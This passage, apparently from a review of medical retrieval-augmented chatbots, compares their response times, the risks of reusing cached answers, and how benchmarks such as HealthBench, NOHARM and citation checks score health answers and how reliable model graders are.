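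| Seconds | Answer retrieval | Extraction | RAG | Closed-book generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding and searching | 0.15 | – | 0.15 | – |
| Reranking | – | – | 0.02 | – |
| Waiting for the model to start | – | 0.20 (twice) | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Writing | – | 0.10 | 1.82 | 5.66 |
| First word reaches the mother | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.10 |
| Full answer reaches her | 0.15 | 0.30 | 2.09 | 5.76 |

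Closed-book generation begins its answer first but takes the longest to finish. Answer retrieval and extraction deliver the whole answer at once because the text already exists. The figures come from different machines, so the proportions are more informative than the totals. At 25 words a second, for example, the RAG answer would take 3.9 seconds, while answer retrieval would still take 0.15 seconds.

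The times in the extraction column are probably too low for a long guideline, which the model must read before it starts. Reading may still take little time compared with writing. In *The Token Tax of Epistemic Accuracy* (2026), a model that received a whole document took 4.69 seconds on average to answer, versus 5.09 with word search and 5.40 with embedding search. With 324 questions per method, these differences could be due to chance. At least one answer with each method took more than 47 seconds.

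### What retrieval adds

In the table, RAG finishes before closed-book generation only because its answer is shorter. Wada, Tanaka and colleagues (2025) found that RAG was slower in *Retrieval-augmented generation elevates local LLM quality in radiology contrast media consultation*. They wrote 100 test questions about contrast media, the injected liquids that make organs and blood vessels show up on a CT scan. Llama 3.2 with 11 billion parameters took an average of 1.31 seconds to answer without documents and 2.58 seconds with four retrieved passages.

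The extra 1.27 seconds may have come from using OpenAI's online service for embeddings and from giving the model more to read and perhaps more to write. Searching the corpus can't explain the delay, since it had only 66 short passages. This version's response times were the least predictable of the five systems timed, and the researchers think this was because retrieval times varied.

In return, the share of answers with a clinically wrong statement, such as a wrong dose, fell from 8 per cent to none, according to the one radiologist who checked them. The test had only 100 questions, so the true rate could still be as high as about 3 per cent. Three commercial models also made no such errors, even without being given documents, but they took longer, at 3.14 seconds for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 4.87 for GPT-4o mini and 7.25 for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

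Wada and colleagues say a hospital could run their system privately on its own computers. But the published times come from GroqCloud, an online service, so the comparison is between cloud services. The researchers also ran the model on a workstation with a powerful graphics card and call its performance there competitive. A hospital with weaker hardware should expect longer waits.

The radiologist ranked answers on clinical quality alone and put GPT-4o mini ahead of Llama with retrieval. Three language models that also scored speed reversed that order, partly because Llama with retrieval answered about two seconds faster.

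### Which search stages pay for their delay

Each stage a developer adds to a search takes time. In *Medical QA dialogue datasets in RAG systems performance evaluation and ChatGPT optimization*, Muhetaer, Yusupu and colleagues (2025) tested several combinations of stages on a corpus of Chinese patients' online questions to doctors and the doctors' replies. GPT-4o answered 250 questions with each version of the search. Overlap is the ROUGE-L score against the original doctor's reply, and the rating is the average for readability, accuracy and authenticity.

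| Search | Mean time (s) | Overlap | Rating out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings only | 3.98 | 0.149 | 4.66 |
| Embeddings, then reranking | 4.03 | 0.155 | 4.73 |
| Embeddings merged with word search | 5.43 | 0.157 | 4.71 |
| Merged, then reranking | 8.85 | 0.140 | 4.71 |

Reranking improved the scores and added only 0.05 seconds. Merging in a word search improved them by about the same amount but added 1.45 seconds. Doing both added almost 4.9 seconds and lowered the overlap score.

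The researchers explain the loss with examples. In one, a patient asked whether a stone in the lower part of the kidney was serious. The merged search returned an advertisement for a machine that breaks up stones, and the reranker moved it up the list because it used similar words. The answer then mixed medical advice with promotional claims and left out the size at which a stone needs treatment.

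The times are somewhat uncertain. The two extra stages add 4.9 seconds when used together, but the times they add separately sum to only 1.5 seconds, so something else must have slowed the combined version. The gains in rating are also tiny, and the paper describes the raters both as "simulated physician raters" and as experienced specialists.

Changing the model affected speed much more. With the slowest search, GPT-5 took 36.69 seconds, four times as long as GPT-4o, and was rated 0.08 points higher.

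Other stages need a language model before the search begins. In *Question Decomposition for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), a plain search took 0.03 seconds, and reranking raised this to 0.88. Using a model to split the question into several smaller ones first raised it to 16.7 seconds, not counting the time to write an answer. The split improved the search on questions that need facts from several documents, and software can store the smaller questions to reuse if someone asks the same thing again.

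### Searching for minutes

A system can also let models search, read and search again. *Multi-step retrieval and reasoning improves radiology question answering with large language models* (Wind, Sopa and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 models on 104 multiple-choice radiology questions. A separate research step searched Radiopaedia, an online radiology reference, for information on each answer option and produced a report with evidence for and against it. The model being tested then read the report and chose an answer.

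The average time per question rose from 54 to 324 seconds, about six times as long. The researchers report a ratio of 6.7 because they averaged the ratios for six groups of models. Average accuracy rose from 67 to 75 per cent, while an ordinary single search reached 69 per cent. On a separate set of 65 exam questions, accuracy rose from 81 to 88 per cent and the time from 35 to 168 seconds.

The average hides large differences between models:

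| Model (billions of parameters) | Seconds alone | Seconds with repeated search | Correct alone (%) | Correct with repeated search (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 (7) | 3.4 | 122.8 | 55 | 71 |
| Llama 3.3 (70) | 78.5 | 216.7 | 76 | 83 |
| Mistral Large (123) | 43.9 | 369.7 | 72 | 81 |
| Qwen 3 (235) | 97.5 | 1,703.3 | 82 | 83 |

Qwen 3 took 28 minutes per question instead of about a minute and a half, and got one more question right out of 104. Two minutes of searching made the small Qwen 2.5 much more accurate. Llama 3.3 without search was faster than Qwen 2.5 with search and at least as accurate, so a hospital that can run Llama 3.3 would do better to start with it.

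Gathering the evidence took about 101.5 seconds per question, whichever model was answering. The rest of the delay came from the models working through the resulting report. A radiologist judged the evidence fully relevant for only 48 of the 104 questions. Average accuracy rose by 13 percentage points on those questions, which implies a gain of only about four points on the others. Reading the evidence also raised the radiologist's own score from 51 to 68 per cent, so the report may be more useful to some users than the model's answer.

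### Time spent on reasoning

Some recent models also write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. *Locally-deployed vs. cloud-based AI in healthcare* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) timed three of these models on 1,000 medical exam questions. The models had to reply with a single letter, so almost all the time went on reasoning and, in some versions, on retrieving passages from 18 medical textbooks. Two of the models ran in the cloud, and the third, a small version of DeepSeek-R1, ran on a laptop with an Nvidia RTX 4060 graphics card.

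| Model | Median time (s) | Slowest 5 per cent took longer than (s) | Correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini-high | 10.1 | 26.8 | 78.2 |
| o3-mini-high with textbooks | 13.3 | 26.0 | 76.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 26.5 | 111.5 | 89.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 with textbooks | 12.5 | 74.0 | 85.6 |
| Small DeepSeek-R1 on the laptop | 16.2 | 50.9 | 55.0 |
| Small DeepSeek-R1 with textbooks | 22.6 | 77.5 | 56.8 |

Retrieval halved the median answer time of the full DeepSeek-R1, probably because the model reasoned less when it had retrieved text to use, but the model also gave 39 more wrong answers. The other two models became slower and no more accurate with retrieval.

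Averages and medians obscure the longest waits. DeepSeek-R1 took almost two minutes or more to answer one question in 20. Its first attempt also failed on 4.6 per cent of questions, because the connection broke, the reply was invalid or no complete reply arrived within 120 seconds. The laptop failed on only 0.2 per cent, but it got nearly half the questions wrong.

### Looking it up by hand

Whether a delay is acceptable depends on how long the alternative takes. In their 2025 pilot study, Ive and colleagues timed doctors finding answers in hospital guidelines, first by hand and then with the line-selection chatbot. The chatbot ran on a single Nvidia A10G server graphics card.

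Answering a set of three questions took a mean of 90 seconds by hand, including finding the guideline on the hospital's internal website, and 34 seconds with the chatbot, including typing. That is about 30 seconds per question by hand and 11 with the chatbot. The chatbot's times also varied less between guidelines, with averages of 27 to 40 seconds, compared with 57 to 178 by hand.

The saving of about 19 seconds per question is probably an overestimate. The time for finding an answer by hand included reading it, but the chatbot's time covered only typing and the software's response. In the later study, line-selection answers averaged 109 words, which take about 27 seconds to read at 240 words a minute. Doctors skim, so they probably still save some time. Shorter answers would save them more, since typing and reading probably take longer than the software's response.

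### Reusing an earlier answer

Most of the delay comes from writing the answer, so one way to save time is to reuse earlier answers. In semantic caching, the software stores each generated answer with its question. It then compares the embedding of each new question with those of the stored questions. If one is similar enough, the software returns its answer. Otherwise the model writes a new one.

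This is answer retrieval from a corpus of generated text, so it is as fast as MomConnect's cards, but the answers haven't been approved. An invented claim can reach everyone who asks a similar question. The system can also send a correct answer to someone it doesn't apply to. "Can I take ibuprofen while breastfeeding?" and "Can I take ibuprofen while pregnant?" differ by one word, but the NHS's answers are close to opposite. A reply the model wrote for the mother of a premature baby could go to a mother whose baby was born on time.

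Shah measured how often caches return wrong stored answers to general questions, none about health. One test used multi-turn conversations under six conditions, including exact repeats, paraphrases and questions whose source documents had changed. In five of the six conditions, a naive cache, which checks only whether questions are similar, returned wrong stored answers to between 26 and 52 per cent of all questions.

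Many of these errors did not come from the cache. When the researcher repeated questions exactly, 88 per cent of the reused answers still counted as wrong, so the model's first answers were probably already wrong or worded too differently from the reference. The sixth condition consisted of similar questions that needed different documents. The naive cache reused an answer for 67 per cent of them, yet none of these answers counted as wrong. That is hard to believe, and the scoring may have missed the errors.

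The condition closest to a change in medical advice is more informative. Shah altered the numbers in the source documents, much as a new guideline might alter a dose. The naive cache then sent a wrong stored answer to 51.5 per cent of questions. A safer version first ran a new search and made four checks:

- The two questions are similar.
- Both searches found mostly the same passages.
- Those passages have not changed.
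- At least 60 per cent of the important words in the stored answer appear in the new passages.

With these checks, the rate fell to 1.5 per cent.

The next table gives averages over all six conditions. Every version used the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5.

| Version | Median time (s) | Questions that received a wrong stored answer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No cache | 1.13 | – |
| Naive cache | 0.65 | 26.1 |
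| Three checks, without the word check | 0.83 | 18.2 |
| All four checks | 1.06 | 6.3 |

The word check provided nearly all the protection, but with it the cache saved only 0.07 seconds. The check can also fail. The NHS covers ibuprofen in pregnancy and in breastfeeding on the same page, so a search for either question might return both passages. The stored answer about breastfeeding would then pass all four checks when a pregnant woman asked about ibuprofen.

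*Beyond Query Similarity* (Pan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) reports a better trade-off between speed and safety. The software it describes lists the conditions under which a stored answer holds, such as the date or the person it concerns, and compares them with the new question. It sends doubtful cases to a second check and has the model write a new answer when the conditions conflict. On 3,225 test pairs, also not about health, 0.2 to 0.4 per cent of the reused answers were unsafe, against 10 to 21 per cent for GPTCache, a widely used caching program. Answering took about 0.6 of the time needed without a cache, including 0.015 for the checks, while GPTCache took 0.45 to 0.56.

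vCache, another caching program, did nearly as well with a simpler precaution. On its strictest setting, it reused slightly fewer answers, took about the same time and had an unsafe rate of 0.8 per cent. Pan and colleagues also tested an adapted version of Shah's method, which reused almost no answers and saved almost no time.

If a service received 1,000 questions a day, roughly MomConnect's volume, and they resembled the pairs in this test, GPTCache on its middle setting would send about 80 unsafe answers a day, and the new software one or two. Real questions would probably contain fewer traps. A health service could also have clinicians review and approve the answers that the cache reuses most.

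### Where seconds matter

Muhetaer and colleagues cite six seconds as the usual limit for a conversational medical chatbot. With GPT-4o, three of their four searches met this limit, while GPT-5 exceeded it by half a minute. The limit reflects how long users will wait rather than any risk to their health. Waiting does no harm to a patient who wants to know which foods contain iron, but someone who gives up on a slow chatbot may ask a faster and less careful one.

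If a question would otherwise wait 20 hours in a helpdesk queue, even the radiology system's average of 324 seconds would be over 200 times faster. Such a service has time for a second model to check each answer, or for a slower model that makes fewer mistakes. He and colleagues likewise suggest slow reasoning models for work that isn't urgent, such as second opinions on complex cases.

Doctors have less time. A doctor who needs a drug dose for a patient who is getting worse can't wait 28 minutes, and might not wait two. A rare failure matters much more than a difference of a second or two between systems, because a doctor who gets no reply after two minutes has to start again by hand.

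In an emergency, the order of the steps matters most. MATRI's fixed rules and embedding comparison run before any search, so a woman whom they flag gets her template almost at once. But in MATRI's main test, most templates came from the risk label that the model writes after the search. With one quick search, this delays the template for a woman with heavy bleeding by perhaps a second or two. If a developer gave MATRI the radiology system's repeated search and still had the model write the label afterwards, she could wait minutes to be told to go to hospital.

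## How health answers are scored, and how far the scores can be trusted

Two researchers who test the same chatbot on the same computer will measure similar speeds, but their scores for the quality of its answers may differ widely if they use different scoring methods, because each method detects different faults. The table lists six methods and, for each, a poor answer that could still score well.

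| Method | What the grader looks for | A poor answer that could score well |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap with a reference answer | Shared words | "You cannot take ibuprofen while breastfeeding", which differs from the right answer by one word |
| Multiple choice, or yes or no | The right option | A correct "yes" without the warning that should go with it |
| Clinician ratings | Overall quality on a scale | A fluent answer with an error the rater doesn't notice |
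| Physician-written rubric | Points that physicians listed in advance | An answer that makes every listed point and adds a mistake nobody foresaw |
| Citation check | A source for each sentence | A faithful quotation of advice that has since changed |
| Harm count | Harmful advice and missing advice | A complete answer that the patient can't understand |

### One answer, three scores

Suppose a breastfeeding mother asks whether she can take ibuprofen. Chatbot A replies, "Yes, you can take ibuprofen while breastfeeding." Chatbot B gives the same reply and adds, "Tell your midwife if your baby starts feeding poorly, and tell your GP if your baby was born early."

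A citation check measures the share of claims that the source supports. If the source is the NHS page on ibuprofen, A's single claim passes, but only two of B's three claims do, because the advice about early birth is on another NHS page.

A rubric gives points for content that physicians decided in advance a good answer should include. Suppose it gives 10 points for saying that she can take ibuprofen, 6 for the advice about poor feeding and 4 for the advice about early birth. Answer A earns 10 of the 20 points and answer B earns all 20.

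A harm count gives more weight to omissions that could do more damage. Suppose clinicians give the advice about poor feeding a weight of 8 and the other two points a weight of 1 each. A covers 1 of the 10 units, so its recall is 0.1. It recommends nothing inappropriate, so its precision is 1. The score combines the two:

score = 2 × 1 × 0.1 / (1 + 0.1) = 0.18

| Answer | Citation check | Rubric | Harm count |
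|---|---|---|---|
| A (the bare "yes") | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| B (with two warnings) | 0.67 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

These points and weights are illustrative, but the arithmetic follows two real tests, HealthBench and NOHARM. A service that relied only on the citation check would choose A, which leaves out the warnings.

### Exam questions and clinicians' ratings

Exam questions have become too easy to separate good systems from one another. *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action* (Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) reports that DR. INFO, a RAG assistant for doctors, answered 95.4 per cent of US medical licensing questions correctly but scored 0.68 out of 1 on 1,000 difficult conversations from HealthBench. Unlike an exam, HealthBench penalises a system for leaving out advice or failing to ask a question. The researchers work for Synduct, the company that makes DR. INFO.

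A system can also answer correctly when its search has failed. *RAG-X* classes 33.9 per cent of responses in its experiments as "lucky guesses", meaning that the model gave the right answer although the search had not found it. Accuracy scores count these as successes, but the same system would fail on questions about a hospital's own rules.

Clinicians can judge a whole answer, but some are much stricter than others. In *Clinical Validation of Medical-based Large Language Model Chatbots on Ophthalmic Patient Queries* (Tan, Elangovan and colleagues, 2026), three eye doctors rated answers from four small medical models to 180 questions from patients. The best model, Meerkat-7B, averaged 4.18 out of 5 from the trainee, 4.08 from the consultant and 3.44 from the senior consultant. The 0.74-point gap between the trainee and the senior consultant is about ten times the largest difference between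 the four searches that Muhetaer and colleagues compared on Chinese patients' questions. If different doctors rate different systems, the result may reflect the doctors more than the systems. The three doctors agreed more on the ranking, all placing the same model first and the same model last.

### How a HealthBench rubric works

OpenAI's HealthBench scores answers against many specific criteria instead of relying on a rater's overall impression. It contains 5,000 realistic conversations and 48,562 criteria, which OpenAI developed with 262 physicians who have practised in 60 countries, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*. The simulated users include members of the public and clinicians. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points. A language model, GPT-4.1 in the original version, decides whether the answer meets each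 criterion.

score = points for the criteria the answer meets / total of all positive points

In an example from Ravichandran and colleagues, a doctor writes that a haemophilia patient is bleeding into a joint and that the patient's blood pressure is still falling after treatment. An answer earns 10 points for telling the doctor to call for emergency help in the first sentence or two, 7 for mentioning fluids and 8 for giving a specific dose of clotting factor. It loses 10 points if it never tells the doctor to call for help. DR. INFO mentioned fluids but gave no dose and did not mention calling for help, so it scored (7 − 10) / 25, or −0.12. An opening sentence telling the doctor to call the emergency team would have raised the score to 17 / 25, or 0.68.

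The average depends on how negative scores are handled. Ravichandran and colleagues describe a procedure that raises each negative score to zero before averaging. *HealthBench-Psych* (Flathers, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) follows OpenAI's procedure, which averages first and raises the result to zero only if it is negative. If Ravichandran's team used the procedure they describe, DR. INFO's worst answers lowered its average less than they would have lowered the averages of the models it was compared with, including GPT-5, which scored 0.46.

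Flathers and colleagues also give the most useful recent scores. In August 2026 they reported results for 20 models on the 610 HealthBench conversations about mental health, which clinicians had helped them pick out. Five models were effectively tied at the top, with scores from 0.610 to 0.627: Kimi K2.6, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-3.5, which many older studies of health chatbots used, scored 0.176. Newer models did not always score higher. Claude Fable 5 scored 0.591, below the older Claude Opus 5 at 0.620, and Kimi K3 scored 0.568, below Kimi K2.6 at 0.627.

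HealthBench treats a refusal as an answer that meets almost none of the criteria. Claude Opus 5 refused 10 of the 610 questions, and leaving those out would raise its score from 0.620 to 0.631. That difference is small, but a chatbot as cautious as the Japanese cancer systems, which left more than half of their questions unanswered, would score very badly even if it made no false claims.

### When the rubric itself is the standard

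HealthBench Professional, a newer set, uses 525 questions from clinicians. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*, GPT-5.4 scored 59.0 out of 100 inside ChatGPT for Clinicians and 48.1 alone, while answers written by physicians scored 43.7. OpenAI built both the test and the product, and The Decoder notes that it is unclear how much of the 11-point gain comes from the product rather than from the way OpenAI designed the test. The physicians' score also measures their typed replies, which aren't the same as the care they would give.

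Longer answers have an advantage under any rubric, because most criteria give points for including something. *InclusionMed* (2026), a set of tests for healthcare AI, explains that HealthBench Professional adjusts its scores for length for this reason. Without this adjustment, a system that sends a short approved card would score lower than a chatbot that covers every possibility, though the card might be easier to act on.

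A rubric can also be wrong. Wong and colleagues compared the 1,135 criteria in HealthBench Professional with medical guidelines, using a language model and some manual checks. They set aside 150 criteria on matters such as formatting. Of the other 985, guidelines supported 881 (89 per cent), did not cover 67 and contradicted 28. The remaining 9 concerned matters on which guidelines acknowledge a lack of evidence. About one clinical criterion in 35 may reward advice that a guideline contradicts. Some of those criteria may reflect newer evidence than the guideline, but a system that quotes the guideline would still lose points on them.

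### Checking each sentence against a source

Another way to score answers is to check whether each sentence has a source. The US standards agency NIST organises TREC, whose yes-or-no questions Fernández-Pichel and colleagues used to compare search engines with chatbots. TREC also runs a track called BioGen. In its first task, described in NIST's *Biomedical Generative Retrieval (BioGen) Track 2024*, systems had to cite references for the sentences of their answers.

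The 2025 round drew 87 entries from 15 teams. *Negation is Not Semantic* (2026), a paper by one of the teams, describes its two tasks. In the first, a system receives a statement and has to find research that supports it and research that contradicts it. In the second, it writes an answer with citations for each sentence. NIST's *2025 BioGen Track* (2026) reports that software called BioACE did the scoring.

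Searching for contradictions can catch errors that ordinary citation checks miss. Suppose a chatbot writes that most breastfeeding mothers can use codeine and cites the UK regulator's 2007 article. The article supports the sentence, so the answer passes a citation check. A system that also searched for contradicting sources should find the regulator's 2013 warning. Neither task would detect a warning that the answer left out, because both check only the sentences in the answer.

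ArchEHR-QA, the contest on patients' hospital records in which VerbatimRAG competed, also checks citations. Its answer key marks the essential sentences of each record, so the scoring can detect missing evidence too. The 2025 score was the average of two parts (Chouhan and Gertz, 2025, *heiDS at ArchEHR-QA 2025*). One was the F1 score for the sentences a system cited, and the other was the average of six automatic comparisons between its answer and the essential sentences.

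The organisers' baseline scored 0.43 for evidence and 0.29 for wording on the 20 practice cases, or 0.36 overall. Chouhan and Gertz also show that a search step that selects every sentence of the record would have an F1 of 0.49, because about a third of the sentences were essential (precision 0.33, recall 1). This would beat the baseline on evidence, but it would not help the patient find the relevant sentences.

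The 2026 contest scores four steps separately, as *Yale-DM-Lab at ArchEHR-QA 2026* (2026) describes:

- Rewrite the patient's question as a clinician would put it, in at most 15 words.
- Pick the smallest set of sentences from the record that supports an answer.
- Write an answer of at most 75 words.
- Match each sentence of a clinician's answer to its evidence in the record.

This makes it easier to see whether a system misunderstood the question, failed to find the evidence or wrote a poor answer from good evidence. The official scores for the written answers still come from automatic comparisons, which can't show whether the answer would give the patient a correct understanding.

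### Counting harm from missing advice

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) counts what could go wrong if a doctor followed an answer as a complete plan. Its 100 cases come from written questions that primary care doctors sent to specialists at Stanford, with details changed for privacy. The latest version includes models tested in mid-2026.

For each case, eight language models suggested possible actions, both good and bad, and the researchers merged these into a total of 4,249. Three physicians rated every action from 1 to 9. Leaving out an action that scores 7 or more is an error, as is recommending one that scores 3 or less. Errors at the ends of the scale (1 and 9) count as severe if all three physicians rated them so, and have a weight of 24. Moderate errors have a weight of 8 and mild ones 1.

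In one case, a woman with advanced skin cancer had a dangerous reaction to an infusion of nivolumab but wanted to continue the drug. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling the next dose and referring her urgently to an allergy specialist, and the grader found no errors. Gemini 2.5 Pro suggested going ahead with extra medicines and a slower infusion, which Wu and colleagues present as an example of a weaker answer.

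Depending on the system, 2.9 to 24.6 per cent of cases contained an error that could do severe harm, and over 80 per cent of these errors were omissions. Doing nothing would have risked severe harm in 37 per cent of cases. This comparison is useful because patients and doctors often have no better source. The percentages are not rates of injury, because a real doctor would add to the plan. The grader also often counted an action as missing when the answer only implied it.

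Four commercial RAG tools for clinicians had the lowest error rates, ahead of the best general models. Kim and colleagues found that retrieval made GPT-5.4 slightly worse, which seems to conflict with this result, but NOHARM compares finished products, and the tools differ from general models in more than their search. When Wu and colleagues asked for complete recommendations, the general models improved and the RAG tools got worse. The researchers think the makers had already given the tools careful instructions, so part of the tools' lead may come from those instructions instead of retrieved documents.

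In a second, randomised experiment, 101 physicians wrote plans for the cases with and without access to AI. Access to GPT-5.4 improved their plans on average, but they often left out its good suggestions. Plans that included every suggestion would have scored higher than both the plans the physicians wrote and the model's. A high score for an answer therefore doesn't guarantee that its user will benefit.

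### An audit of 606 flagged claims

Many studies use one language model to count the unsupported claims in another's answers, but few check whether the model doing the counting was right. Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, did check, in November 2026. They wrote 160 questions from four European guidelines on heart disease, 100 describing a patient and 60 asking for facts. An experienced hospital doctor approved the questions.

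The system they tested works in five steps:

1. GPT-5.4 answers the question from memory in six or seven sentences.
2. GPT-4.1-mini, a cheaper model, splits the answer into single claims.
3. For each claim, software fetches the five most similar guideline passages.
4. GPT-4.1-mini labels the claim as supported, refuted or unverifiable.
5. GPT-5.4 rewrites the refuted claims, and the software checks the new answer again, for up to three rounds.

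The researchers tried four ways of searching the guidelines and ran each three times, which gave 1,920 final answers. In the first round of checks, GPT-4.1-mini marked 606 claims as refuted. The researchers then compared each of these claims with the guidelines, and the doctor confirmed all the errors that they counted as real.

| What the audit found | Claims | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The claim contradicts the guideline | 284 | 46.9 |
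| The claim agrees with the guideline, and the checker was wrong | 235 | 38.8 |
| Another source supports the claim, and the guideline doesn't contradict it | 50 | 8.3 |
| The claim follows a different version of the guideline | 37 | 6.1 |

The checker's precision is the share of flagged claims that were real errors:

precision = 284 / 606 = 0.469

The checker's precision ranged from 44.7 to 50.6 per cent across the four search methods. A study that relied on this checker would report about twice as many errors as it had really found. If advice from an outdated guideline also counts as an error, as a patient might expect, precision rises to 53 per cent (321 of 606).

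The checker also missed errors. The doctor reviewed 100 claims the checker had accepted, without seeing any model's verdict, and found five wrong. After adjusting for how they chose the sample, the researchers estimate that 3.2 per cent of accepted claims were wrong, or about 452 of 14,274, with a plausible range of 95 to 963.

By the checker's verdicts, 606 of 14,880 claims were wrong, or 4.1 per cent. The audit implies about 736 (284 + 452), or 4.9 per cent. The two rates are close only because the checker's false alarms roughly balanced the errors it missed. That balance could easily change with another checker or subject, so a plausible error rate does not prove that a checker works.

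### Errors that correction removed, and errors it added

A single run flagged 36 to 41 per cent of the errors the audit had confirmed, and three runs together flagged 71 to 80 per cent. The researchers recommend running the check three times, which costs only a few cents per question. But they also describe one initial answer per question in each run, so the three runs probably started from different answers, and a run could have missed an error because its answer didn't contain it. The audit also confirmed only errors that at least one run had flagged, so a single run finds a smaller share of all errors than these figures suggest.

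Rewriting fixed most of the errors the checker had caught, but it also introduced new ones. If the checker wrongly refutes a correct blood pressure limit, for example, GPT-5.4 is told to fix it and may replace the right number with a wrong one. The final answers still contained 76 refuted claims, of which 27 were correct. The other 49 were real errors, and 17 of them (35 per cent) came from the correction step.

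These 49 errors were spread over 32 of the 1,920 final answers, or 1.7 per cent. The number of erroneous claims fell from 284 to 49, a factor of just under six. Masimov and colleagues describe a reduction by roughly a factor of ten, from 284 errors to 32, but this compares a count of claims with a count of answers.

The 1.7 per cent also counts only claims that the checker still marked as wrong at the end. If about 452 wrong claims had slipped past it and most had stayed in the final answers, there would be roughly one wrong claim for every four answers. The five errors that the doctor found were small but not trivial. For instance, two answers gave a threshold of 175 heartbeats a minute where the guideline gives 170. The researchers suggest adding a simple comparison of numbers and recommendation strengths, which would have caught four of the five.

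The software doesn't check claims about the individual patient, which it labels unverifiable because a guideline can't confirm them. For example, it checks a claim that the guideline recommends surgery above a certain measurement, but not the conclusion that this patient should have surgery.

### How well a model can replace a human grader

Masimov and colleagues also gave the claims to a second checker, GPT-5.4. Agreement between the two checkers was moderate, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.505, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Both checkers refuted 383 of the 606 claims, and 234 of those were real errors. Counting a claim as an error only when both checkers refute it would raise precision from 47 to 61 per cent but miss 50 of the 284 real errors. It would not remove mistakes that both checkers make, and GPT-5.4 had also written the answers it was judging.

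NOHARM's grader did much better. Its agreement with three physicians (kappa 0.80 on 1,410 ratings) was about as high as the physicians' agreement with one another (0.78). Its task is easier, because physicians have already listed the good and bad actions and the model only has to recognise them in an answer. The cardiology checker has to decide whether a guideline passage contradicts a claim, which requires medical judgement about units, patient groups and exceptions.

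HealthBench also breaks grading into small decisions, and the choice of grader affects the scores far more than the ranking. Flathers and colleagues had GPT-4.1, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash grade the same answers from 20 models. All three ranked the models almost identically, but Gemini's scores averaged 0.122 higher than Claude's, which is seven times the gap between the first and fifth models. A developer could therefore appear well ahead of its competitors by choosing a more lenient grader.

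Asking a model for an overall rating is riskier. In Tan's study of eye questions, GPT-4-Turbo ranked the models much as the doctors did, with a rank correlation of 0.80. But there were only four models, so the two rankings differed by one swap of neighbouring models, and a random ranking would match the doctors' at least that closely one time in six. GPT-4-Turbo also gave high scores to the worst model, MedLLaMA3-v20, although a quarter of that model's responses contained fabricated information. One described cataract surgery as "laser photophosphorylation". A hospital that approved any model above a fixed score might have approved this one, even though the ranking was close to the doctors'.

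### Rubrics outside the countries that shaped them

*Beyond the Rubric* (Dey, S and colleagues, 2025) used HealthBench to test Myna Bolo, a WhatsApp chatbot on sexual and reproductive health for women in an underserved community in Mumbai. The chatbot combines RAG with software that recognises what kind of question a woman is asking, and it can refer her to a human expert. The researchers, some of whom work for the charity that built it, gave it 330 HealthBench questions. The automatic grader consistently gave low scores, including to several answers that local health workers rated highly.

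| Question | Myna Bolo's answer | What the rubric rewarded |
|---|---|---|
| What are the laws on breastfeeding in public? | No law forbids it in India; a shawl gives privacy | US laws and differences between countries |
| Which fish are safe in pregnancy? | Low-mercury fish sold in India, such as rohu and pomfret | A list based on the US market |
| What does it cost to have a contraceptive coil fitted? | Free in government hospitals; private fees vary | US insurance cover and prices in dollars |
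| My period is two weeks late. Is this normal? | Common causes, and a pregnancy test "if there's a chance" | An explicit test recommendation for anyone sexually active |

Despite the first three cases, the rubric could still suit a chatbot with users worldwide. The questions don't say where the person lives, so such a chatbot should mention that laws and prices vary. Myna Bolo's users are known to be in Mumbai, and American law would only confuse them. The rubric is therefore a poor fit for a local service, and low scores on it are weak evidence of whether the women who use the service get good answers.

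The fourth case has more to do with strict grading. The answer did suggest a test, in words that avoid asking about sex in a community where sex before marriage is taboo, but it scored zero on that criterion.

Other cases are harder to explain by cultural differences. A woman who had given birth two weeks earlier wrote that she was crying every day, couldn't sleep and wanted medicine or a home remedy. The chatbot Myna Bolo suggested herbal tea, warm milk, meditation and seeing a doctor. The rubric rewarded naming antidepressants, which its developers had reason to avoid. But she may have had postnatal depression, and a good answer in any country would stress that she needs prompt care.

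Dey and colleagues also left out the 86 questions (26 per cent) that Myna Bolo couldn't answer. Some were about other countries and some required specialist knowledge, such as the official US guidelines on preventing HIV after a needle injury. Excluding them is fair because the service was never meant to answer them, but HealthBench's usual scoring would have counted each refusal as a failure. The researchers propose keeping HealthBench and adding dated checks for each region.

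### A test built with the people who use chatbots

Hamna, Bhat and colleagues (2025), in *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up*, began with users instead of physicians. They interviewed five Indian health organisations about the questions people ask, then paid 15 native speakers of Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam to write questions of their own. These included whether women who often wear jeans, especially at night, are less likely to have children, and whether papaya leaves help with dengue fever.

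Twenty-three native speakers judged whether answers from three models were clear, helpful, accurate and complete, choosing "yes", "somewhat" or "no" for each. GPT-4o and Sarvam-M, an Indian model, rated the same answers. The researchers did not write reference answers, partly because many questions have no single right one.

The two models used as judges, GPT-4o and Sarvam-M, gave nearly every answer close to top marks, while people's ratings varied much more. On individual answers, the models' scores correlated at only about 0.13 with people's scores and about 0.40 with each other. The top-ranked model in side-by-side comparisons also depended on the judge. People ranked answers from the Chinese model Qwen3 highest, while GPT-4o ranked Sarvam-M's highest. Sarvam-M ranked Qwen3's answers above its own.

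The low correlation doesn't prove that the models judged badly, because there is little variation to correlate when almost every score is near the maximum. The human raters were also not clinicians, and the accuracy question asked whether the information *seemed* trustworthy based on general knowledge. They could tell whether an answer suited an Indian family, but they might not notice a wrong dose. Physicians in another country would probably have the opposite problem. A test of a local service therefore needs clinicians to judge the medicine and users to judge whether they could follow the advice.

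### What a fair comparison has to record

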